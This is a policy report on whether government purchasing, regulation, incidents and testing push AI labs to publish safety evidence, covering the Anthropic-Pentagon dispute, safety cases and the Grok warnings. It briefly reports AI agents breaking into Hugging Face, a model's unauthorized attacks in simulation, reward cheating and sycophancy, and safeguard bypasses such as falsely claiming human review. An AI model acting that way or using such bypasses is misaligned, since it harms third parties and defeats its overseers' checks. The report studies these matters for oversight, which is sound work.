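Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the majority had interpreted the law too broadly, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. She said Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

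On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling on the company's supply chain label. Anthropic argued that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On November 18, the government urged the full court to reject the request, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

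The surviving designation is narrower than Hegseth's original threat. It covers the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts and subcontracts. A defence contractor can still use Claude for other work, and civilian agencies can still buy it.

### The cost of refusing

Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. No court has confirmed that figure, and the company had an interest in showing serious harm. In April, the D.C. Circuit called the financial risk "relatively contained". Investors still bought the company's shares. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on November 19, the most any company had raised in this way.

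The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year on average, but the Pentagon put a much larger sum at stake by threatening Anthropic's business with other agencies and thousands of contractors. Most buyers of safety evidence don't have this leverage. A city that dislikes a vendor's FactSheet can cancel its own purchase, but it can't stop the vendor's other customers from buying.

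Anthropic refused anyway, so weighing lost sales against the cost of compliance explains only part of its decision. The company told the court that removing the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It may also have worried about losing staff or the trust of other customers. Amodei says it had earlier given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

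The Pentagon may have been harmed as well. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. Those restrictions would go well beyond the two exceptions that Anthropic and Judge Lin described. Without the full terms, it is hard to tell whether he was describing a different policy or exaggerating.

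### Pressure against safeguards

The dispute is strong evidence that a government buyer can influence a lab's terms. Anthropic offered to drop most of its restrictions after the Pentagon demanded it, while keeping stricter rules for commercial customers. The offer meets the tests of timing and of whether the change would have happened anyway, but it falls short on substance because the talks failed before the wider terms took effect. The looser policy that the Pentagon already had by January 2026 is a better example, because Anthropic actually made that change.

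In both cases, the buyer wanted fewer limits. A defence ministry in a hurry may want a model that refuses less, and if several labs sell models of similar quality, it can choose the one with the fewest restrictions. Competition then rewards labs for relaxing safeguards, though it could also reward them for producing good safety evidence if the buyer asked for that instead.

The appeals court's ruling adds a legal risk for labs that sell to the military. The majority held that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulating it, whatever the company's motive. Labs routinely train models to refuse dangerous requests, so the same reasoning could apply to ordinary safeguards. The Pentagon would still have to find a national security risk, and a lab that accepts all lawful uses probably has little to worry about.

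The ruling could make it more awkward for a lab that wants to keep some limits to hand over candid safety evidence. A report showing that a model reliably refuses certain tasks, even under pressure, would reassure a buyer worried about misuse, but a defence buyer worried about refusals could use it to argue that the vendor is a risk.

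## Why labs publish safety evidence: purchasing, regulation, incidents and reputation

Frontier labs were publishing safety evidence before the White House told agencies to ask AI vendors for it. Since then, new laws have led OpenAI to document more kinds of risk, and an incident in July 2026 very likely pushed it toward safety cases. The best evidence that purchasing influences disclosure comes from business customers. Companies that sell models mainly to other businesses disclose far more than the rest, although the gap is widest in what they disclose about how they built their models, rather than about how dangerous the models are.

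### What came before the purchasing memoranda

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI publishes a system card for GPT-4 | Lab publication |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy | Lab publication |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its Preparedness Framework | Lab publication |
| March 2024 | Researchers propose safety cases for advanced AI | Research |
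| October 2024 | OMB encourages agencies to obtain red-teaming documents | Purchasing |
| April 2025 | OMB replaces that memorandum | Purchasing |
| April 2025 | OpenAI updates its Preparedness Framework | Lab publication |
| August 2025 | The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI takes effect | Regulation |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Regulation |
| December 2025 | OMB tells agencies to request a system card or similar document | Purchasing |
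| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Regulation |
| February 2026 | Anthropic publishes its first Risk Report | Lab publication |
| May 2026 | OpenAI publishes its Frontier Governance Framework | Lab publication |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Incident |
| September 2026 | OpenAI publishes guidelines for safety cases in training | Lab publication |
| October 2026 | GSA's AI contract clause takes effect | Purchasing |
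| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect | Regulation |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 came out 19 months before OMB's October 2024 memorandum, so the memorandum can't have caused it. Labs also began writing safety frameworks before the memorandum. These set out how a company will keep the risks of its best models acceptable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first trial of a framework to that September and counts twelve frameworks in all. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dates the company's first version to September 19, 2023.

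In 2023, labs had little reason to expect federal buyers to demand safety evidence. Regulation was a more obvious prospect, and Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that voluntary frameworks may partly be an attempt to prevent it. Governments also asked for evidence directly, though not as customers. Around the time of a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would reduce severe risks.

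The idea of safety cases for AI didn't come from federal purchasing either. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) wanted to prepare companies and regulators to decide whether a system was safe enough to train and deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, published in the same month as OMB's first memorandum, proposes them for self-regulation and government regulation. The UK's AI Security Institute later promoted them. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues present them as a way for labs to carry out the plans in their own frameworks.

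OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, the same month OMB issued its second memorandum, but little else connects the two. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attributes the changes to OpenAI's own testing, outside experts and "lessons from the field". The memorandum mostly let each agency choose what to ask for, so it gave OpenAI no particular reason to revise its framework.

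It's also unclear how much the framework commits OpenAI to. Coggins and colleagues compared it with a catalogue of 24 categories of AI risk and found that it gives priority to evaluating only three dangers, requires no evaluation, and lets the chief executive override the company's safety advisers. Their standard is strict, and most company policies would fail it, because the researchers treat a voluntary policy as a request rather than a demand. But a vendor can change such a framework after giving it to an agency.

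### Whether disclosure grew along with government buying

The best measure of how much AI companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the risk level at which it would hold back a model. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then submit corrections.

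| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 |

The average score fell between the 2024 and 2025 editions, when OMB issued its first two purchasing memoranda. This seems to count against the theory that government demand increases disclosure. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5, and in August 2025 all three agreed to supply chatbots to federal agencies.

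However, the fall is hard to interpret. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, made several others stricter, and added companies that disclose very little. Every company in the 2024 index wrote a report for the researchers, but only seven of the 13 did in 2025, so the researchers had to search public sources for information on the rest. The 2025 index also came too early to properly test the effect of federal buying. The researchers were already scoring the reports when GSA signed its first deals with the labs, and they finished in December 2025, the month of OMB's neutrality memorandum. The index therefore gives no sign that federal buying increased disclosure, but it doesn't rule out an effect.

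A lab can be secretive about how it built a model and still publish a fair amount about the model's dangers. The total scores don't show this, because most of the 100 indicators concern matters such as training data, energy use and who the customers are. OpenAI scored 35 overall and earned no points for disclosing its training data's properties or its use of computing power, but both it and Anthropic met three of the five indicators on risk and four of the five on mitigations.

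Even there, outsiders can check little of what companies publish. Only four of the 13 companies tested their model's risks before release and reported the results at release. Only IBM published enough for an outsider to repeat its risk tests, and no company did so for tests of its mitigations.

#### Disclosure for the sake of reputation

The index has no money to spend and no legal power, yet it has clearly led companies to disclose more. In 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators in their reports for it. Some of this was trivial, such as confirming that they didn't use human workers to create training data, but several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used. In 2025, some also disclosed for the first time how they protect their models from theft.

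This is better evidence of cause and effect than we have for any of the purchasing memoranda. The researchers asked a specific question, and the company published something it hadn't published before. A buyer with a standard list of narrow questions might get similar results, especially if it published competing companies' answers side by side.

Reputation seems to put only limited pressure on companies. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five ranked in the middle. They suggest that the biggest labs want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to seek a high one. Companies can also ignore the index. The researchers contacted 23 companies in 2025, and most declined to write a report or didn't reply, including one that said its team was too busy.

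### What the EU code and California's law require

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe. They can meet these duties by signing the Code of Practice or by showing compliance another way. The code took effect on August 2, 2025, with penalties due a year later. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 1, 2026, according to TensorFeed.

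OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to serve as both the account of catastrophic risks that California requires and the public summary of its safety framework that the EU code calls for. It covers four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model.

| | EU code and SB 53, as OpenAI applies them | Federal purchase |
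|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Severe harm from a model | Political bias, accuracy and data security |
| What the developer writes | A framework, reports on its models and a justification for accepting the remaining risk | Usually documents it already has |
| Who can read it | Anyone can read the framework | The agency |
| Incidents to report | Critical safety incidents | Security incidents that may affect government data |
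| Which models are covered | Any the rules apply to, whoever buys them | The one the agency is buying |

The justification for accepting risk is the closest thing to a safety case in any of these rules. OpenAI says it records why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. A federal buyer would find such a document very useful, but OMB's memoranda don't tell agencies to ask for one.

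A lab also can't escape these laws by making a separate government version of its model, as it can with a contract.

#### Signs that regulation changed the content

OpenAI (2026) said its new framework explains how its practices fit "emerging legal requirements". A company's stated reason isn't proof of its motive, but two differences from its earlier framework support it.

In April 2025, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion risks outside its Preparedness Framework. Thirteen months later, its document for regulators included harmful manipulation as one of four dangers. The EU code lists it as a systemic risk, and Wan and colleagues point out that Google also added it to its framework. OpenAI had been moving in the opposite direction, so it probably wouldn't have made this change without the code.

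The new framework also covers smaller disasters. Under the Preparedness Framework, harm counts as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The new one starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI acknowledges that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophe differently from the framework it wrote for the law.

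Both differences show that regulation affected what OpenAI wrote, but they are weaker evidence that it changed what OpenAI tests. The company calls its work on manipulation "exploratory" and says it is only beginning to develop a way to assess the risk. It also says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law, so much of the new document describes things it was already doing. The law may still help by making those practices harder to drop quietly.

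Regulation has done less to increase public disclosure. Wan and colleagues say the AI Act requires developers to publish little beyond a summary of their training data, and the code only encourages them to consider publishing more. Companies that had signed at least part of the code scored 11.2 points higher on the index than those that hadn't. But the researchers think the code was too new to have caused the difference, and companies that already disclosed more may have been more willing to sign.

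New York's RAISE Act won't take effect until January 2027. It could explain earlier disclosures only if labs were preparing for it.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports contain some of the most detailed safety evidence any lab has published. The first report assesses how much catastrophic risk the company's models pose, given their capabilities and the protections in place. Anthropic describes the report as part of implementing version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it adopted on February 24, 2026.

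On the same day that Anthropic committed to publishing more safety evidence, Hegseth gave it three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Its most prominent government customer was therefore pressing it to remove limits. SB 53 is a more plausible outside influence on the commitment, because the law had taken effect less than eight weeks earlier. But Anthropic had been publishing and revising safety policies since 2023, and it could probably have complied with the law by publishing much less.

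*Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on the August 2026 report, supports this. Thezvi expected little from the reports but concluded that Anthropic was revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. That conclusion assumes Anthropic isn't leaving out the worst information, which outsiders can't easily confirm. The February report includes a redacted appendix, and GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request an outside review of the reports.

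The August report also shows how a government can influence a lab's evidence without buying anything. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 model with its usual safeguards removed and with deliberate access to the internet, and reported "sustained, potentially harmful activity". The blog rud.is (2026) argues that this test was the immediate reason cyber risk drove more of the report's changes than anything else, affecting its sections on misalignment, monitoring and security. Offensive cyber is not one of the four threats that Anthropic's policy requires it to assess. This is one reader's interpretation, but it suggests that an awkward finding from a competent tester can change a lab's safety reporting more than a request for documents can.

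Anthropic has also written at least one safety case about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic says his team identified nine ways a model could cause harm and wrote a couple of pages on each, explaining why their evidence showed the risk to be low. They had hoped to organise the case around a few large claims but ended up defending a few dozen small ones.

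Bowman says Anthropic had worked on such safety cases for more than two years. A buyer that asks for one during a purchase lasting a few months will therefore get it only if the lab has already done most of the work for another reason.

### OpenAI's safety cases after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI changed how it trains models as well as what it publishes. In August, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it worked to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports.

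OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on September 29. It covers reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, but not the use of finished models. A model can learn to cheat if cheating earns a reward. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three kinds of protection: training that doesn't reward cheating, secure environments that keep the model contained, and live monitoring that can stop a run.

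IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under the guidelines, a lab should submit a written safety case before a frontier training run of this kind. Several senior managers, such as the chief scientist and the head of safety, would review it, and each could veto the run. Managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This would give them a personal reason to read it, which the officials who approved the Nimrod safety case seem to have lacked.

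OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve. It says it published the guidelines to be transparent about its thinking and invite feedback. In November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced and said its stronger requirements dated from the Hugging Face incident (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

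The incident is a better explanation for the guidelines than purchasing, although the dates alone could suggest otherwise. GSA issued its final AI clause on September 28, the day before OpenAI published the guidelines, and OpenAI's new agreement with GSA was due to begin on October 1. But the clause doesn't appear to require a safety case, and it deals with products that handle government data, while the guidelines deal with training. OpenAI also started changing its training in the weeks after the incident, when the clause was still a draft.

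The incident was only one of the causes. In August, OpenAI had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own framework, a level that would have required stronger safeguards even without the incident. Anthropic had already written a safety case, so the idea was familiar to the labs. The incident probably led OpenAI to adopt safety cases sooner and to apply them to training as well as release.

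The changes affect how models are trained as well as what labs document. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and continuously tests whether its strongest models can escape. The guidelines recommend storing transcripts of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter, which would give future auditors a reliable record. Feakins and colleagues criticized AI safety cases for concentrating on the finished model, and the guidelines at least start at an earlier stage. Because the safeguards apply during training, every customer gets a model developed under them.

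A buyer still sees very little of this. The managers who read the safety case work for the company that wants to train the model, and the guidelines give a general description without the argument for any particular run. OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists other material about the company's failures: six initial reports on misaligned models, along with findings about unauthorized activity by its models that affected Australian government websites. In that case, a government got an explanation because an incident affected it, whether or not it was a customer.

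### The best cases for purchasing

xAI looks like a promising test, because it disclosed very little before GSA agreed to buy its models in September 2025. It scored 14 on the 2025 index, tied for the lowest, and met none of the indicators on risks or mitigations. If government buyers insisted on safety evidence, the sale should have led to a visible improvement. But the low score mainly suggests that GSA was willing to buy from a company that had published almost nothing about its model's dangers. The index scored Grok 3, so it would miss anything xAI published about a later model. xAI had also signed part of the EU code by late 2025, which would be at least as good an explanation for any new safety documents as a contract worth 42 cents per agency.

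A page written for OMB's neutrality memorandum would be more direct evidence of purchasing's influence, as NOVA's compliance papers are for the British defence directive. But a frontier lab has little reason to write one, because it already has the documents on the memorandum's minimum list, and gathering them in one place would only save officials some time. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework five months after the memorandum. This case for purchasing is weak, because the framework's introduction names the two sets of legal rules it must satisfy and several standards that influenced it, but no purchasing rule.

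One of those standards is ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its work on AI. Business customers can ask a company for a certificate showing that an outside auditor has checked it against the standard. OpenAI's reference to ISO 42001 is modest evidence that such standards shape a lab's internal procedures, but OpenAI lists it alongside US government guidance, safety laws and METR's ideas, so its separate effect cannot be measured. Because the standard concerns management, a certificate is little evidence of how dangerous a company's models are.

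#### What business customers seem to get

The index gives much stronger evidence that customers affect disclosure in general. Four of the 13 companies sell their models mainly to other businesses: IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon. They averaged 68 points, more than twice the average for companies that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues think a business needs to know more than an ordinary user, because a business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks. IBM advertises its models on the basis of "enterprise-grade trust".

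Part of the gap could come from how the researchers gathered information. All four business-focused companies wrote their own reports, which tends to raise a company's score, while Anthropic, xAI and several others didn't. But Google and OpenAI, which sell to both businesses and consumers, also wrote their own reports and averaged only 38, so self-reporting doesn't seem to explain the whole gap.

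Four companies are too few to settle the question. Amazon scored just 39, and one company that refused to take part said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for businesses that sell to other businesses. IBM and AI21 Labs also release their model weights, and companies that do so tend to score higher.

The gap is widest for information about how companies build their models, where the business-focused companies earned about five times as many points as the others. The gap is much smaller for safety evidence. On the five risk indicators, the four companies averaged 60%, the same as OpenAI and Anthropic. Business customers may care more about whether a model was trained on pirated books, which could get them sued, than about whether it would help a stranger plan an attack.

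This fits the broader pattern in purchasing, where customers can get suppliers to disclose what affects the customers themselves. The harm from a dangerous model would mostly fall on other people, so even a careful business may not ask about it. A government has more reason to ask because it is responsible for their safety too, but its purchasing staff may not see that as part of their job.

### What OpenAI asks governments for

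OpenAI now publicly asks governments to require more of AI companies. Its September 9 statement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), calls for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. In a separate post, the company said international standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. In about December, it proposed that labs prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

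These proposals may partly serve OpenAI's own interests, since a company that helps write the rules can make them easier for itself to follow. But its argument about competition is reasonable. OpenAI says its pause in training was costly and that it couldn't know whether other labs were being as careful. A requirement that applied to every lab would stop careful labs from falling behind. A purchasing rule offers much less protection, because a rival can decline to sell to the government and keep its other customers.

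The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds and what governments would do. OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published a series of its own scores, calculated with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

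## When the buyer or an outside auditor does the checking

A government can test a model itself or have an independent auditor inspect the lab, rather than trust the vendor's documents. Tests by the US and British governments have led OpenAI and Anthropic to strengthen safeguards on products that anyone can buy, which no purchasing rule has clearly done. But the labs took part voluntarily, and no purchase formally depended on the results. When federal testers raised serious concerns about xAI's Grok, GSA kept it off one platform but didn't withdraw its contract, and the Pentagon later expanded its use of Grok.

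### How governments test models

The main federal tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), often tests the same models.

| Arrangement | What testers get | What others can see | Whether a purchase depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and GSA | Models on a federal trial platform, used for real government tasks | Guidelines and checklists for agencies | No stated condition |
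| CAISI and the labs | Models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Some findings, mostly through the labs | No stated condition |
| UK AISI and the labs | Much the same, sometimes with prototype safeguards and internal policies | Some findings, through UK AISI and the labs | No stated condition |

CAISI's agreement with GSA, signed in March 2026, comes closest to linking testing with purchasing. It supports USAi, a platform where federal staff can try models from several labs at no cost. In *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), NIST promises guidelines for testing a model before an agency deploys it, and tools for measuring how well it works afterwards. GSA says CAISI will also help it choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests in real federal workflows. Agencies that lack experts could then use methods they would struggle to design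 themselves, including for the automated assessments that GSA's AI clause entitles them to run.

However, neither agency has said that a model must reach a minimum score to stay on GSA's schedules. Their stated aim is to help agencies adopt AI faster and with more confidence. The tests are meant to cover performance, security and functionality, so an agency could learn that a chatbot summarizes benefit claims well without learning whether it would help someone make a weapon.

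CAISI studies the more dangerous abilities under separate agreements with the labs. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These agreements let the government test models before and after release, including on classified systems, and experts from other agencies can take part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The announcement says the agreements drive "voluntary product improvements", but it includes no promise to publish results and no mention of purchasing.

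Some results do become public. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes a joint test by CAISI and UK AISI, under their earlier names. More recently, OpenAI summarized tests by both institutes in its system card for GPT-5.5. In one of UK AISI's tests, the model had to carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and it succeeded in one of ten attempts. UK AISI also publishes findings itself. In September 2026, it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did. None of the US federal rules on buying AI requires a purchasing officer to act on that report.

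The US government can also influence a release without buying anything. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that the company showed the government its plans and the models' abilities before launch. At the government's request, it then began with a preview limited to a small group of trusted partners. The government would find it very hard to secure that kind of change to a release decision through a purchasing contract.

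### Flaws that labs fixed

The best-documented fixes came from UK AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025. From May, the institute tried to get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent (released in July) and GPT-5 (released in August). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the two teams met about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again.

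OpenAI gave the testers far more access than customers get. They could use versions of the models with some guardrails removed, read internal policies on biological misuse and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and switch off individual safeguards to test the others. The testers wrote more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed its products, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its classifiers, the models that detect dangerous content.

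Anthropic gave CAISI and UK AISI access to its classifiers before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found they could get past early versions by falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the content, and Anthropic patched that weakness. Another attack hid harmful exchanges so well that the company redesigned its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

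The labs don't say exactly which fixes came before which release. Anthropic says only that the testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment. Some fixes came after release. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent after its launch and combined them with a trick for hijacking the AI. The attack worked about half the time and could have let a sophisticated attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

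With GPT-5.5, an outside tester found a flaw but couldn't check the fix. During tests for the launch, UK AISI spent six hours developing a single method that defeated the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so UK AISI couldn't confirm that the final safeguards worked. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives the same account of UK AISI's findings. OpenAI says the final safeguards blocked all the serious cyber attacks that its other outside testers had found and verified. That is some reassurance, but it doesn't establish whether the safeguards would have stopped UK AISI's method.

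These cases largely meet the tests for crediting a government with a change, because the fixes followed specific findings and altered safeguards as well as documents. It is harder to know what would have happened without the government's testing, since OpenAI's biological safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of testing by its own staff and others. But UK AISI found some weaknesses that people without its access and expertise would have struggled to find, so OpenAI would probably have fixed at least a few of them later or not at all.

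Most of the details come from the two labs, which have an interest in looking cooperative. The government testers broadly agree with the labs' accounts, though. OpenAI reports that UK AISI thinks the safeguards became substantially stronger, and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" at both companies, but refers readers to the companies' own posts for the details.

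The labs mainly improved the filters and monitoring around their models. None of these accounts describes a lab retraining its main model because of a government test. But the labs used the stronger safeguards in their ordinary products, so customers who had never asked for a test result also benefited.

### The warnings about Grok

Grok is the best available case for studying how a buyer responds to bad evidence, because federal staff examined the model and some of their conclusions became public.

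| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | The National Security Agency reviews several models and finds particular security concerns with Grok |
| July 2025 | Grok posts antisemitic messages on X, and the Pentagon signs an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million |
| September 2025 | GSA says Grok 4 met its guidelines and agrees to the 42-cent deal |
| February 2026 | News breaks of a critical GSA report, and of a Pentagon deal to use Grok on classified systems |
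| August 2026 | The Pentagon adds Grok to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff |

GSA responded to the messages on X. FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* cites reporting that an earlier deal had collapsed because of them. GSA's AI safety team then tested Grok 3 and Grok 4, tried to reproduce the problem and looked for its cause. An official said the agency concluded from the results that staff could use Grok 4 within the team's guidelines.

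GSA may not have been free to decide on the tests alone. Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* relays a Wired report, based on internal emails, that the White House had told GSA's leaders to add xAI to its approved vendors. That was in August 2025, before GSA announced the deal.

A later GSA report was much harsher. It found that Grok 4 fell short of the agency's "safety and alignment expectations" for general use in government, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces scrutiny from federal agencies amid Pentagon-Anthropic standoff*. The report described the model as sycophantic (too eager to agree with users) and easy to corrupt with biased data. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) adds that, without added guardrails, the model tended to comply with unsafe requests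 in general, not only in unusual cases.

The two GSA findings don't necessarily conflict. A model could be acceptable for some tasks under an agency's guidelines and still be unsuitable for general use without extra protection. Without both sets of results, outsiders can't tell whether the later tests were stricter or covered a different setup, or whether GSA's standard in September was too low.

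#### What the buyers did

GSA kept Grok off USAi, largely over safety concerns, according to the Journal's sources, although officials were told to put xAI's logo on the site. This denied xAI a good way to win over federal staff. But agencies could still buy Grok for 42 cents as late as November 2026. Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing service, told the Journal that the agency had followed its procedures and was determined to keep Grok "on schedule", by which he probably meant in its catalogue of approved products.

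Ignorance doesn't seem to explain GSA's decision. Futurism relays the Journal's account that the concerns reached Ed Forst, the head of the agency.

At the Pentagon, the evidence mattered more at first. Under President Biden, its AI office declined to use Grok, partly because xAI hadn't done enough red-teaming, people familiar with the matter told the Journal. This is one of the few reported cases of a government customer turning down a frontier lab over weak safety evidence. The security agency's review also put off some parts of the department. That changed with the July 2025 agreement. The Pentagon's chief of responsible AI left in February 2026, reportedly in part because he thought safety had become an afterthought.

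By then the Pentagon also wanted a model without Anthropic's limits on military use, and xAI had accepted "all lawful" uses. In August, more than three million military staff, civilian employees and contractors became eligible to use Grok through GenAI.mil. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the product had cleared Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest security level for sensitive but unclassified data. That level concerns where the data is held, so clearing it doesn't address GSA's complaint about how the model responds.

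Civilian agencies didn't always wait for test results either. The Energy Department began a trial of Grok at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in June 2025. The department still listed pre-deployment testing as in progress in 2026, when FedScoop's *An Energy Department-run national lab is piloting xAI’s Grok* described the trial.

Something other than indifference may explain the Pentagon's decision. Officials found Grok good at imitating an enemy in war games, where a willingness to say unpleasant things is useful. The Pentagon may also have added its own guardrails, and xAI may have fixed the worst problems by August. In March, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth whether the department had required xAI to address the concerns and whether it had run its usual tests on Grok. Public answers would be the best evidence of whether the warnings had any effect.

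Most of the Journal's account comes from unnamed people, some of whom presumably opposed the purchase. But the Journal quotes the GSA report directly, and Gruenbaum's statement didn't dispute that the report existed. On the available evidence, bad results delayed one deal and limited how staff could reach the model, but other priorities decided whether the government would buy it. The government treated Anthropic far more harshly over contract terms than it treated xAI over these findings.

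### What a full audit would see

Government testers mostly examine models and their safeguards. A lab's public model can pass these tests even if the lab has poor security or uses a more dangerous model internally. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that independent auditors inspect the whole company.

Auditors would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and wider social harms such as addiction to chatbots. They would compare what the lab says with what it does, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and good practice elsewhere. Depending on the level of the audit, they could examine the model's internal workings, study how the lab trained it, check how the lab divides its computing power, read records of decisions and interview staff.

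Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest of the four levels of assurance as a starting point for all frontier AI, and the second-lowest for the most advanced labs in the near future. The lowest level matches the best current practice, so a buyer that demanded it would mostly make other labs catch up with the most open ones. The second-lowest goes beyond current practice because auditors would rely less on the lab's own statements. Auditors can't reach the two highest levels without further research and pilot projects.

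A lab has good reason to protect some of this information. Under the proposal, only part of the audit team would see the most sensitive material, on the lab's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The lab's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report. Others would get a summary or a redacted version. Government buyers would presumably be among them unless they negotiated for more, so an audit could give an agency a reliable conclusion without letting it check the reasoning.

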